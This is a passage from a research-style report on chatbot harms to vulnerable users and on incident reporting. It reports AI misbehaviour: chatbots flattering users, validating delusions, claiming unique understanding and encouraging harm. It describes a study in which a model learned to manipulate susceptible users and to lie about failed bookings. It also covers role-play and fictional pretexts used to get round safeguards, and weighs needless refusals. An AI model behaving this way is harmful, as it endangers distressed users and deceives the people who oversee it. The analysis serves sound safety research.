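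Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never dropped it, even after the tenth. The researchers compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and the newer one dropped the referral sooner in every pair. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half.

The chatbots that gave up soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That might reassure someone with nobody else to talk to, but it is uncomfortably close to what ChatGPT told Adam when he felt invisible.

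While the user was refusing help, only 2 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies included a question about the user's safety, compared with all of Claude Opus 5.5's. A person could plausibly be safer with a chatbot that keeps asking about their safety than with one that keeps referring them to a phone number.

Chatbots rarely asked why a user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (about 2%) asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues point out that suicide prevention courses teach ordinary people to ask about such obstacles. Nobody has yet tested whether more people would accept help if a chatbot asked about them.

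## What do these behaviours imply for training?

Developers could train a chatbot to ask why someone is turning down help, much as they have trained it to recommend a helpline. Training probably also contributed to most of the harmful behaviours that recur in the cases. The evidence for some behaviours includes controlled experiments or a company's admission, but the link to training is little more than a reasonable guess for others.

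| Behaviour | Likely cause in training | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Validating despair or false beliefs | Rewards for replies that users like; training for warmth | Strong |
| Claiming unique understanding or discouraging contact | The same rewards; drift away from the assistant's usual character | Moderate, from simulated users |
| Claiming to be conscious or in love | Drift in assistants; deliberate design in companion apps | Moderate for assistants, strong for companion apps |
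| Accepting a fictional pretext | Training to help writers and to judge requests by their stated purpose | Moderate |
| Supplying information after a refusal | Safety training that covers the refusal better than what follows it | Weak |
| Weakening safeguards in long conversations | Safety training on mostly short exchanges; consistency with earlier replies | Strong for the effect, moderate for the causes |
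| Flags that led to no action or warning | None, because the company decides what happens | None |
| Repeated referrals without effect | Rewards for giving a referral, whatever the chatbot does next | Weak |

How companies handle flagged users needs a remedy other than training, because no change to the model would have made OpenAI's leaders report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Companion apps also differ from assistants, because a character like Daenerys is meant to profess love.

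### How popular replies turn into flattery

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot's replies. Reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's signals are meant to measure, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it.

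A modest change in the weights given to different training signals can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, a user is sure that a colleague is plotting against him, and the model writes one reply that gently questions this and another that agrees. A signal for accuracy and safety gives the questioning reply 0.8 and the agreeing reply 0.6, while a signal for what users like gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the first signal counts for 70 per cent of the total, the questioning reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 60 per cent, the agreeing reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

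One such result hardly changes the model. But over many thousands of conversations, agreement with the user may be the main thing the winning replies share. Training then strengthens agreement on every subject, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

Users also rate a reply within moments, before they know what it will lead to. A man whose chatbot has just agreed that his mother is spying on him may well press the thumbs-up button, and nobody asks him to rate the reply again a month later.

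### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

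The updated GPT-4o flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured success partly by the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

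OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce sycophancy, because companies seldom describe their own training failures in such detail. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called the explanation an early assessment.

The update also explains few, if any, of the deaths. Adam Raine died two weeks before it, and Amaurie Lacey, Alice Carrier, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking all died after OpenAI had restored an earlier version. Alex Taylor died on the day the rollout finished, but he was already mourning Juliet. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the problem evidently predated the update.

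Adam's parents allege that OpenAI acted more deliberately, loosening its written rules on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Since OpenAI rewards replies for following its written rules, changing them could affect the model through training. But OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. That doesn't sound like the blanket refusal that the parents say OpenAI abandoned in 2024. The written rules and the training may not have matched, and OpenAI's internal records could show whether they did.

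### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues deliberately trained models on this kind of approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small, already safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In one setting, another language model played users who told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. That model also rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

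When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them, though that result was partly built in. More worryingly, when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice, the chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and still advise the others sensibly. Encouraging everyone would have lost it far more approval than it gained, but the susceptible users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it learned to use those hints. The exact hint was unimportant, since the chatbot also learned to target these users when nothing described them as gullible.

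Average scores would not reveal such a model. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but a travel-booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

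The experiment used simulated users and models much smaller than ChatGPT's, and the therapy conversations ended after a single reply, so it does not show that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable people. But it means that OpenAI could not have ruled this out by checking that most users were happy.

### Does warmth make a model less truthful?

A company might try to avoid flattery by asking only for a friendlier tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a chatbot's tone can be changed without affecting its accuracy. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. Then they asked each model factual and medical questions with known answers.

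The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief stated by the user. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

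Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models still refused openly harmful requests as often as the originals, so a refusal test would not have revealed the errors.

These were factual questions, not conversations with people losing touch with reality. But Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas also expressed strong feelings together with false beliefs to their chatbots. People probably learn to soften the truth for someone who is upset, and models trained on their writing seem to learn to do the same.

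Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its own products. In December 2025 it reported tests in which newer Claude models took over real conversations where an older model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 10 per cent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which could annoy people, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. The scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations that needed correcting, but the gap between the two models fits its explanation.

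### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company did not explain why this degradation might occur.

One likely reason is that developers have trained models mostly on short exchanges. Short examples are easier to write and rate, and reinforcement learning over many replies is harder. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found the process too unstable to be useful. A model trained to refuse a dangerous request in the first message may not have been trained to refuse it in the thousandth, after months of affection and private jokes.

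The chatbot's own earlier replies are another likely cause. Anthropic explains that a model treats these replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change the direction of a conversation. After ChatGPT had told Adam that it alone saw him, a reply urging him to show his mother the injury would have been less consistent with what it had already said.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several Anthropic authors, looked for a cause inside the model. They asked three openly available models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed most in this activity along a line with the ordinary helpful assistant near one end and mystical or theatrical characters towards the other. The researchers could then measure where a model was on this line during any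 reply.

In conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed near the assistant's end. They moved away from it when simulated users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the models on whether they were conscious. In one conversation, Alibaba's Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Meta's Llama claimed a special relationship with a lonely user and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Replies far from the assistant's end were more likely to be harmful, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The risk also depended on whether the model was playing an angel or a demon.

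A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation. The measurements therefore don't quite show a model leaving its role simply because a conversation is long, as the word "drift" may suggest. Long conversations may be risky largely because people's messages become more intimate or disturbed. That can't be the whole explanation, since *DelusionEval* found that GPT-4o and other models responded worse to the same messages when they also received more of the earlier conversation.

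Lu and colleagues also tried a remedy they call activation capping. They set a minimum position on the line and adjusted the model's internal activity only when its position fell below that minimum, by just enough to raise it to the minimum. This cut harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safeguards by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the lonely user, the capped Llama identified the suicidal message as a sign of serious distress.

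Nobody has published such results for ChatGPT or Gemini. The method would also be a poor fit for companion apps, because it keeps the model behaving much like an ordinary assistant, and people use those apps to talk to other kinds of characters.

### Better rewards and longer training conversations

If users' immediate approval is a bad reward, clinicians could judge the replies instead. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with an October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standards were 65 to 80 per cent less common in real use than with the August version. The table shows the results of OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

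| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, August 2025 | October 2025 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% |

An automated grader produced the two middle columns. In its results, failures in emergencies such as psychosis fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of almost nine-tenths, whereas the clinicians found a drop of about two-fifths. The grader's results compare the new model with the August model and the clinicians' compare it with GPT-4o, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI had said that the August model already handled such emergencies better than GPT-4o. A likelier reason is that OpenAI used the same written definitions to teach the model and to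 grade it, which makes the clinicians' smaller figure safer to rely on.

OpenAI found that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A reward based on one clinician's opinion would teach the model some of that person's preferences along with good practice, so a developer would need several opinions on each difficult reply.

The same update improved replies about violence much less, so better training on distress evidently doesn't do much to stop a chatbot from helping an attacker. According to a technical supplement from OpenAI, the share of acceptable replies to difficult requests about violent wrongdoing rose from 78 to 83 per cent, while the share for extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent.

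A reward based on the user's later wellbeing would address the problem of timing more directly. A company could ask volunteers a month later how they were sleeping, whether they were seeing friends and whether the chatbot had helped, and reward the kinds of conversation that preceded good answers. There seem to be no published results from a chatbot trained this way. The answers would arrive slowly and would also reflect other events in the volunteers' lives, and the people who had fared worst might not reply.

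Return visits would be a bad reward signal for training, because they don't distinguish people who find a chatbot useful from people who depend on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent but did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. According to The Decoder, a leaked internal OpenAI document from January 2025 counted "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. Neither document shows that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal.

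Training on long conversations has more evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually. The rate of safe replies in long conversations rose by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, but by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. GPT-5.5 still nearly always fell short when Peart and colleagues scattered the signs of distress, though they tested it without the app's extra safeguards.

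Anthropic published absolute scores. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 4.1, the company's previous leading model. When the models took over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly, Opus 4.5 scored 91 per cent and Opus 4.1 scored 36 per cent. If the results carry over to ordinary use, a model can learn to recover from its own earlier mistakes, which would have mattered in Adam's last two weeks.

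### Fictional pretexts and what follows a refusal

A model has to help novelists write dark scenes, but developers can train it to leave out details that someone could use to cause harm. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, even if that answer is partial or general. For a novelist whose character plans a suicide, the model could describe the character's thoughts and the family's grief without giving usable instructions. If GPT-4o had behaved this way, Adam would have gotten little usable detail by claiming that he was building a character.

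Newer models still have this weakness. In Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than an earlier one to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. Reviewers also saw Fable 5.1 relax a limit it had already set, and sometimes give related practical details after refusing a request outright. These failures were not widespread, but they are the same kinds of failure described in the Raine and Lacey complaints.

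OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users its systems had marked as high-risk. It used automated attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and results also improved against attackers kept out of training, so that improvement was not just memorisation. However, the self-harm and violence tests are OpenAI's own, and it chose the conversations.

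### Do tests before release prevent harm?

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. By October it had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. Without such tests, a company may not know that a new model behaves worse.

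But a company can know that a model has got worse and release it anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that one version of GPT-5.1 scored slightly below the October model on mental health, though still above the August one. *Beyond Simulations* recorded a much larger decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in handling suicide and self-harm. The two tests used different prompts and standards, but both give reason to doubt that each new model will improve on the last.

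Anthropic likewise found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of this by changing the hidden instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. That is faster than retraining, but it protects only people who use Claude there. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own instructions and may leave out those precautions.

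On single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3 per cent of the time without Anthropic's instructions and 100 per cent with them. But single messages are easier to handle, and hardly any of the published cases depended on a single message.

### What training can't fix

A model can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old by their writing, and either can lie about their age. OpenAI's age-estimation system moves anyone it identifies as a minor to a more protected version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2025). GPT-6 Astra's training includes rules for that version, such as refusing romantic role-play and never presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Those rules won't apply if the system mistakes a minor for an adult.

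Other companies exclude minors from some or all of their products. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors, and Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to confirm that they are 18 or over. Software flags users who mention being younger, and Anthropic closes their accounts if it confirms that they are. A limit like Character.AI's could have prevented Sewell Setzer's last exchange if the company had known his age, but it would also send some teenagers to apps with fewer safeguards.

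Parental controls can't help adults, and five of the eight people whose suicides followed long use of ChatGPT were adults. The nearest equivalent for adults is a trusted contact, but they have to choose one while they are well enough to want one.

Software outside the model can also help protect users. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, whichever model the user had chosen. This works only if the system recognises that a conversation is sensitive. OpenAI admitted that its filters had sometimes let harmful content through because they rated its severity too low. Such a system can fail badly, as it did with the photograph from Adam's last night, which scored zero.

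Human reviewers can use judgement, but they would have a great deal to review. If about 1.8 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, spending five minutes on each would take 150,000 hours a week, the work of about 3,750 full-time staff. That is expensive but not impossible for a company of OpenAI's size, and software could put the most urgent cases first. Reviewers would also need a useful way to respond to what they read, especially if company policy ruled out calling the police about self-harm.

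A simpler approach is to show crisis resources and end the conversation, as Google's public policy provided. This would have prevented the worst of what ChatGPT wrote to Zane during his last hours, but it would also have left him alone by the lake with a phone number. Connecting him to a person before closing the chat would have been much better.

### What caution costs

Some people talk to a chatbot about suicide because they can't face telling anyone else. If it refuses, they may conclude that the subject can't be talked about, and they may not call a helpline either. Current models seldom refuse harmless questions about suicide. Fable 5.1 refused 0.45 per cent of harmless test messages about suicide and self-harm when given Anthropic's instructions, and none without them.

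The same instructions prevented about seven harmful replies per 1,000 risky messages and caused between four and five needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. That trade-off seems good if risky and harmless messages are equally common, because a harmful reply to a suicidal person can do far more damage than a refused question about prevention research. But if harmless messages are a hundred times as common, the instructions would cause more than 60 needless refusals for every harmful reply they prevented, and some of those refusals would reach people who were working up the courage to say more.

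A refusal rate also doesn't capture replies that engage but read like a form letter. Alice Carrier had told ChatGPT that crisis lines did not help her, so repeating the number would have been nearly useless, even though it would have complied with many safety rules. Clinicians who rate single replies may favour a careful paragraph that contains every recommended element, but someone who receives that paragraph for the tenth time may stop reading it. Developers could reduce this problem by having clinicians judge whole conversations and by rewarding replies that ask what the person needs.

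The loss of privacy is harder to measure. ChatGPT needs a record of warning signs to connect them across separate conversations, which it apparently failed to do before the attack at Florida State University. OpenAI's solution is the safety summary, a short factual note that a special model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With them, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe replies 52 per cent more often in tests involving harm to others and 39 per cent more often in tests involving suicide and self-harm.

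The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a crime writer as dangerous, or a bereaved person as suicidal, without either knowing why its answers had changed. People who learn that such notes exist may also hide their feelings, as Sophie Rottenberg did from her therapist. Letting users see and edit the notes would help correct mistakes, but it would also show someone planning an attack what the system had detected.

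## How could incident reporting be standardised?

Regulators could judge safeguards like these much better if companies had to report cases in which the safeguards failed. The public now usually learns of a case because someone outside the company happened to look. Of 23 widely reported deaths and attacks since 2021, relatives brought 14 to light, often after finding the chats on a phone or computer. Police work or court proceedings revealed seven. Journalists revealed the link to ChatGPT in the other two cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg's and Jesse Van Rootselaar's. No chatbot company told the public first, although OpenAI contacted the police itself after two of the attacks.

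Cases are more likely to be found this way when the person left an unlocked phone and had a relative determined to search it, and someone who lived alone may have had nobody to look. Juliana Peralta's parents did not learn of her conversations about suicide until more than a year after her death.

### Which schemes would have caught these cases?

A reporting scheme must specify who files a report, which events count, when the report is due and who can read it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) surveys the proposals and finds that their designs and aims differ and sometimes conflict. The table applies seven existing or proposed schemes to Adam Raine's suicide and the Tumbler Ridge attack, as if each had been in force at the time.

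| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving AI | None | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| OECD framework | Anyone | Harm that AI led to, or plausibly could | None | Depends on who adopts it | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death | National authorities | No | No |
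| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Arguable | Arguable |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; yearly totals | Yearly from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office, then the public | Only within a total | Only within a total, if at all |
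| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Operators of regulated chatbots | None; periodic safety plan | Left to regulations | New regulator; the public sees less | Only within totals | Only within totals |

The two schemes that clearly cover both cases are voluntary. Editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions and do not require proof that the AI was to blame. But most entries are based on news stories, so the database misses many incidents that the press does not report.

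The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a standard set of questions that any country or database can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps 29 of 88 possible questions drawn from four existing resources. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The product's name and version are optional, so a valid report could omit whether the person used GPT-4o or GPT-5. No question covers how long the person had used the product or how good the evidence is.

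The framework has two features that most laws lack. Submitters must state their relation to the incident, so readers can tell a company's report from a relative's. It also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Van Rootselaar's first account could have counted as a hazard in June 2025, eight months before anyone died.

### The European and Californian rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to report deaths and other serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start date. A law that took effect in July 2026 has since postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028.

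Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the delay as applying to the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have changed. That makes little practical difference, because the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list anyway.

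Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is a better fit. A code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a ten-day limit for reporting cases where a model has probably contributed to a death. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the official form to 4 November 2025, so it was available before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

A death counts under the Act if the AI led to it directly or indirectly, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, so it could conclude in good faith that it did not have to report it. It is also unclear whether the duty to report extends to deaths outside the EU. The forms go to the regulator, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one about Tumbler Ridge.

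California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with much larger disasters. A "critical safety incident" includes a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A teenager's suicide falls far outside that definition, as does an attack in which a person kills eight people.

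SB 243, also from California, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that ChatGPT may count. Operators will have to describe their precautions against suicide and report how many crisis referrals they issued in the past year, but they won't have to report deaths. Most readers would take a high number of referrals as a sign of a careful company, yet Adam's case could have added more than 100 to the count.

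### Canada's proposal after Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced its online safety bill four months after the attack. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require each chatbot operator to send the commission a safety plan. The plan must set out the criteria, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to tell the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It must also state how many times the operator told the police, which agencies it told and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan leaves out the circumstances.

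These rules would reveal little about a case like Van Rootselaar's. The words "if any" let a company comply by stating that it has no criteria. The plan counts the warnings a company gave, so OpenAI's decision in June 2025 to give none would not appear in it. The bill's chatbot provisions don't require companies to call the police or report individual incidents. Social media companies would have to keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it in Canada, but the bill has no matching rule for chats.

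Other parts of the bill would help outsiders find cases. Users could flag harmful replies to the company, and anyone in Canada could write to the Commission about them. Researchers approved by the Commission could get access to company data.

The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. Those regulations could add items to the safety plan, including the decisions not to warn anyone.

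British Columbia's attorney general has also proposed going further, asking for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, though Karadeglija notes that he may have meant only the existing bill (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

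### What other fields do

Drug companies also sell products to people who may already be ill. In the United States they must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them too. A report needs only an identifiable patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and an event. It doesn't need proof that the drug caused the event, so a company can't withhold a report by blaming the illness, a safeguard that Article 55 lacks.

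Even so, most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. Reports also tend to increase after a drug has been in the news, and a well-publicised lawsuit would probably increase reports about a chatbot in the same way. The number of reports can't be used to calculate a drug's risk unless the number of people who took it is also known.

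Since 2021, American rules for automated driving have required companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not it caused the crash. The version issued in 2025 gave companies five days to report. Investigators can then work out whether the system contributed. But some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers rely on complaints, so the company that monitors its cars most closely can appear to have the worst safety record. The reports also omit the number of miles driven.

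A similar rule for chatbots might cover every suicide within 30 days of the user's last message. For ChatGPT, that could mean about 2,000 deaths a week, most of which OpenAI would never hear about. A narrower, more practical rule would require the company to report a suicide or serious attack when a relative, the police, a coroner or a lawyer told it about the incident and the user's account contained related messages. The company would not have to accept any blame.

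That would still miss close calls. Aviation workers in the United States can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has run the system since 1976 and removes names before sharing anything. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents aren't protected.

Something similar would have let the OpenAI employees who disagreed over Van Rootselaar's account describe the decision to an outside body without leaking it to a journalist. Bill C-34 would go some way towards this by letting an employee write to the Commission and ask it to keep their name confidential. An official who revealed the name could be fined up to $5,000 for a first offence. Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, though, because they come only from people worried or conscientious enough to write.

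The National Violent Death Reporting System, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, records suicides and other violent deaths whether or not anyone complains or the family hires a lawyer. Staff in every state combine death certificates with coroners' and police reports and record more than 600 details, such as mental illness, recent crises and whether the person had told anyone about their plans.

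Adding a field on chatbot use would be fairly cheap, but a yes-or-no answer would mislead because investigators often have no reason to search a phone. The field should distinguish "no use found after a search" from "nobody checked". For comparison, researchers would also need to know how many similar people who are still alive use chatbots in the same way. The data also take more than a year to appear, which is too slow to catch a fault in a new model.

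### A minimum report

No single type of reporting is enough. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. For chatbots, a relative or a coroner could open a report, and the company would then have to add the information that only it has. The eight fields below would be enough to compare cases.

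| Field | What to record | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Date, place, deaths and injuries | OECD framework |
| Product and model version | Product, exact model, and settings such as memory or a character | OECD framework, where name and version are optional |
| Length of use | First and last use, hours a week, recent changes | Drug reports, which record the dates of treatment |
| Flags and actions | Each flag, who reviewed it, and what the company did or decided against | OECD framework and Bill C-34, with decisions not to act added |
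| Kind of involvement | Encouragement, information, reinforcing a delusion, failure to act, or none found | Adapted from the OECD framework |
| Strength of evidence | The best source for each claim, from a court finding down to one person's account | New |
| Other risk factors | Illness, earlier attempts, drug use, recent losses, other sources of information | National Violent Death Reporting System |
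| Preserved logs | Who holds them, whether they are complete, and how long they will last | Bill C-34's rule for social media |

The OECD's list of possible links between an AI system and an incident needs some changes. Its "failure to act" entry covers cases where the system did not detect or respond to a problem it should have handled. In Tumbler Ridge, the software detected a problem, but people decided not to call the police. Incident reports should therefore record failures by the model separately from failures by the company.

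Each claim needs its own evidence rating, because one case can include both an admission and a rumour. Each report also needs a case number. A regulator could then keep the names private, match reports of the same death, and publish only the case numbers.

Companies should publish usage figures alongside the incident reports, broken down by model, age group and hours of use. Researchers could then at least compare reported deaths per million users, or per million hours, across models. Differences in reporting could still skew these comparisons, as they do with cars.

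### The report for Tumbler Ridge

This is what the form would contain if someone filled it in from public information in early December 2026.

| Field | Known or claimed | Unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 10 February 2026, Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia; eight people killed, and the attacker killed herself | Nothing important |
| Product and model version | ChatGPT, through two accounts | Which models she used, and when; her settings |
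| Length of use | From June 2025 or earlier; OpenAI says her use later fell by more than 90 per cent | Dates of first and last use; hours of use; the company's figure, which nobody has checked |
| Flags and actions | OpenAI flagged and closed the first account, and did not warn the police | Flags on the second account; whether executives overruled the safety team |
| Kind of involvement | The company did not act on a warning; ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her and gave her information | Whether any reply affected the attack |
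| Strength of evidence | OpenAI's admission about the first account; magazine excerpts from the chats | How representative the excerpts are |
| Other risk factors | Suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment, drug use, earlier contact with the police | Her treatment in the last months; her use of other AI tools |
| Preserved logs | The federal court has chat logs, and police have data from every company they asked | Whether the court's set is complete |

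The evidence about the chats is becoming stronger. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She noted that many of the chats were already public in media coverage. That suggests the magazine's quotations match at least part of the record, though she made no finding on this. She also wrote that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, which belongs under both flags and risk factors in an incident report.

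OpenAI could fill in much of the right-hand column immediately, including the models, the dates and the later flags. It knew about the attack by 12 February, when it contacted the Canadian police. A ten-day deadline would have expired on 22 February, four days before the company explained itself in its letter to Canada's AI minister.

A duty to report near misses would have mattered more. If companies had to tell a regulator whenever human reviewers closed an account over possible violence, someone outside OpenAI would have known about the June 2025 decision eight months before the attack. The regulator might have done nothing, since it could receive thousands of such reports and would not be a police force. But it could have asked OpenAI why staff disagreed and whether the company would notice if a banned user returned.

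### Could reporting do harm?

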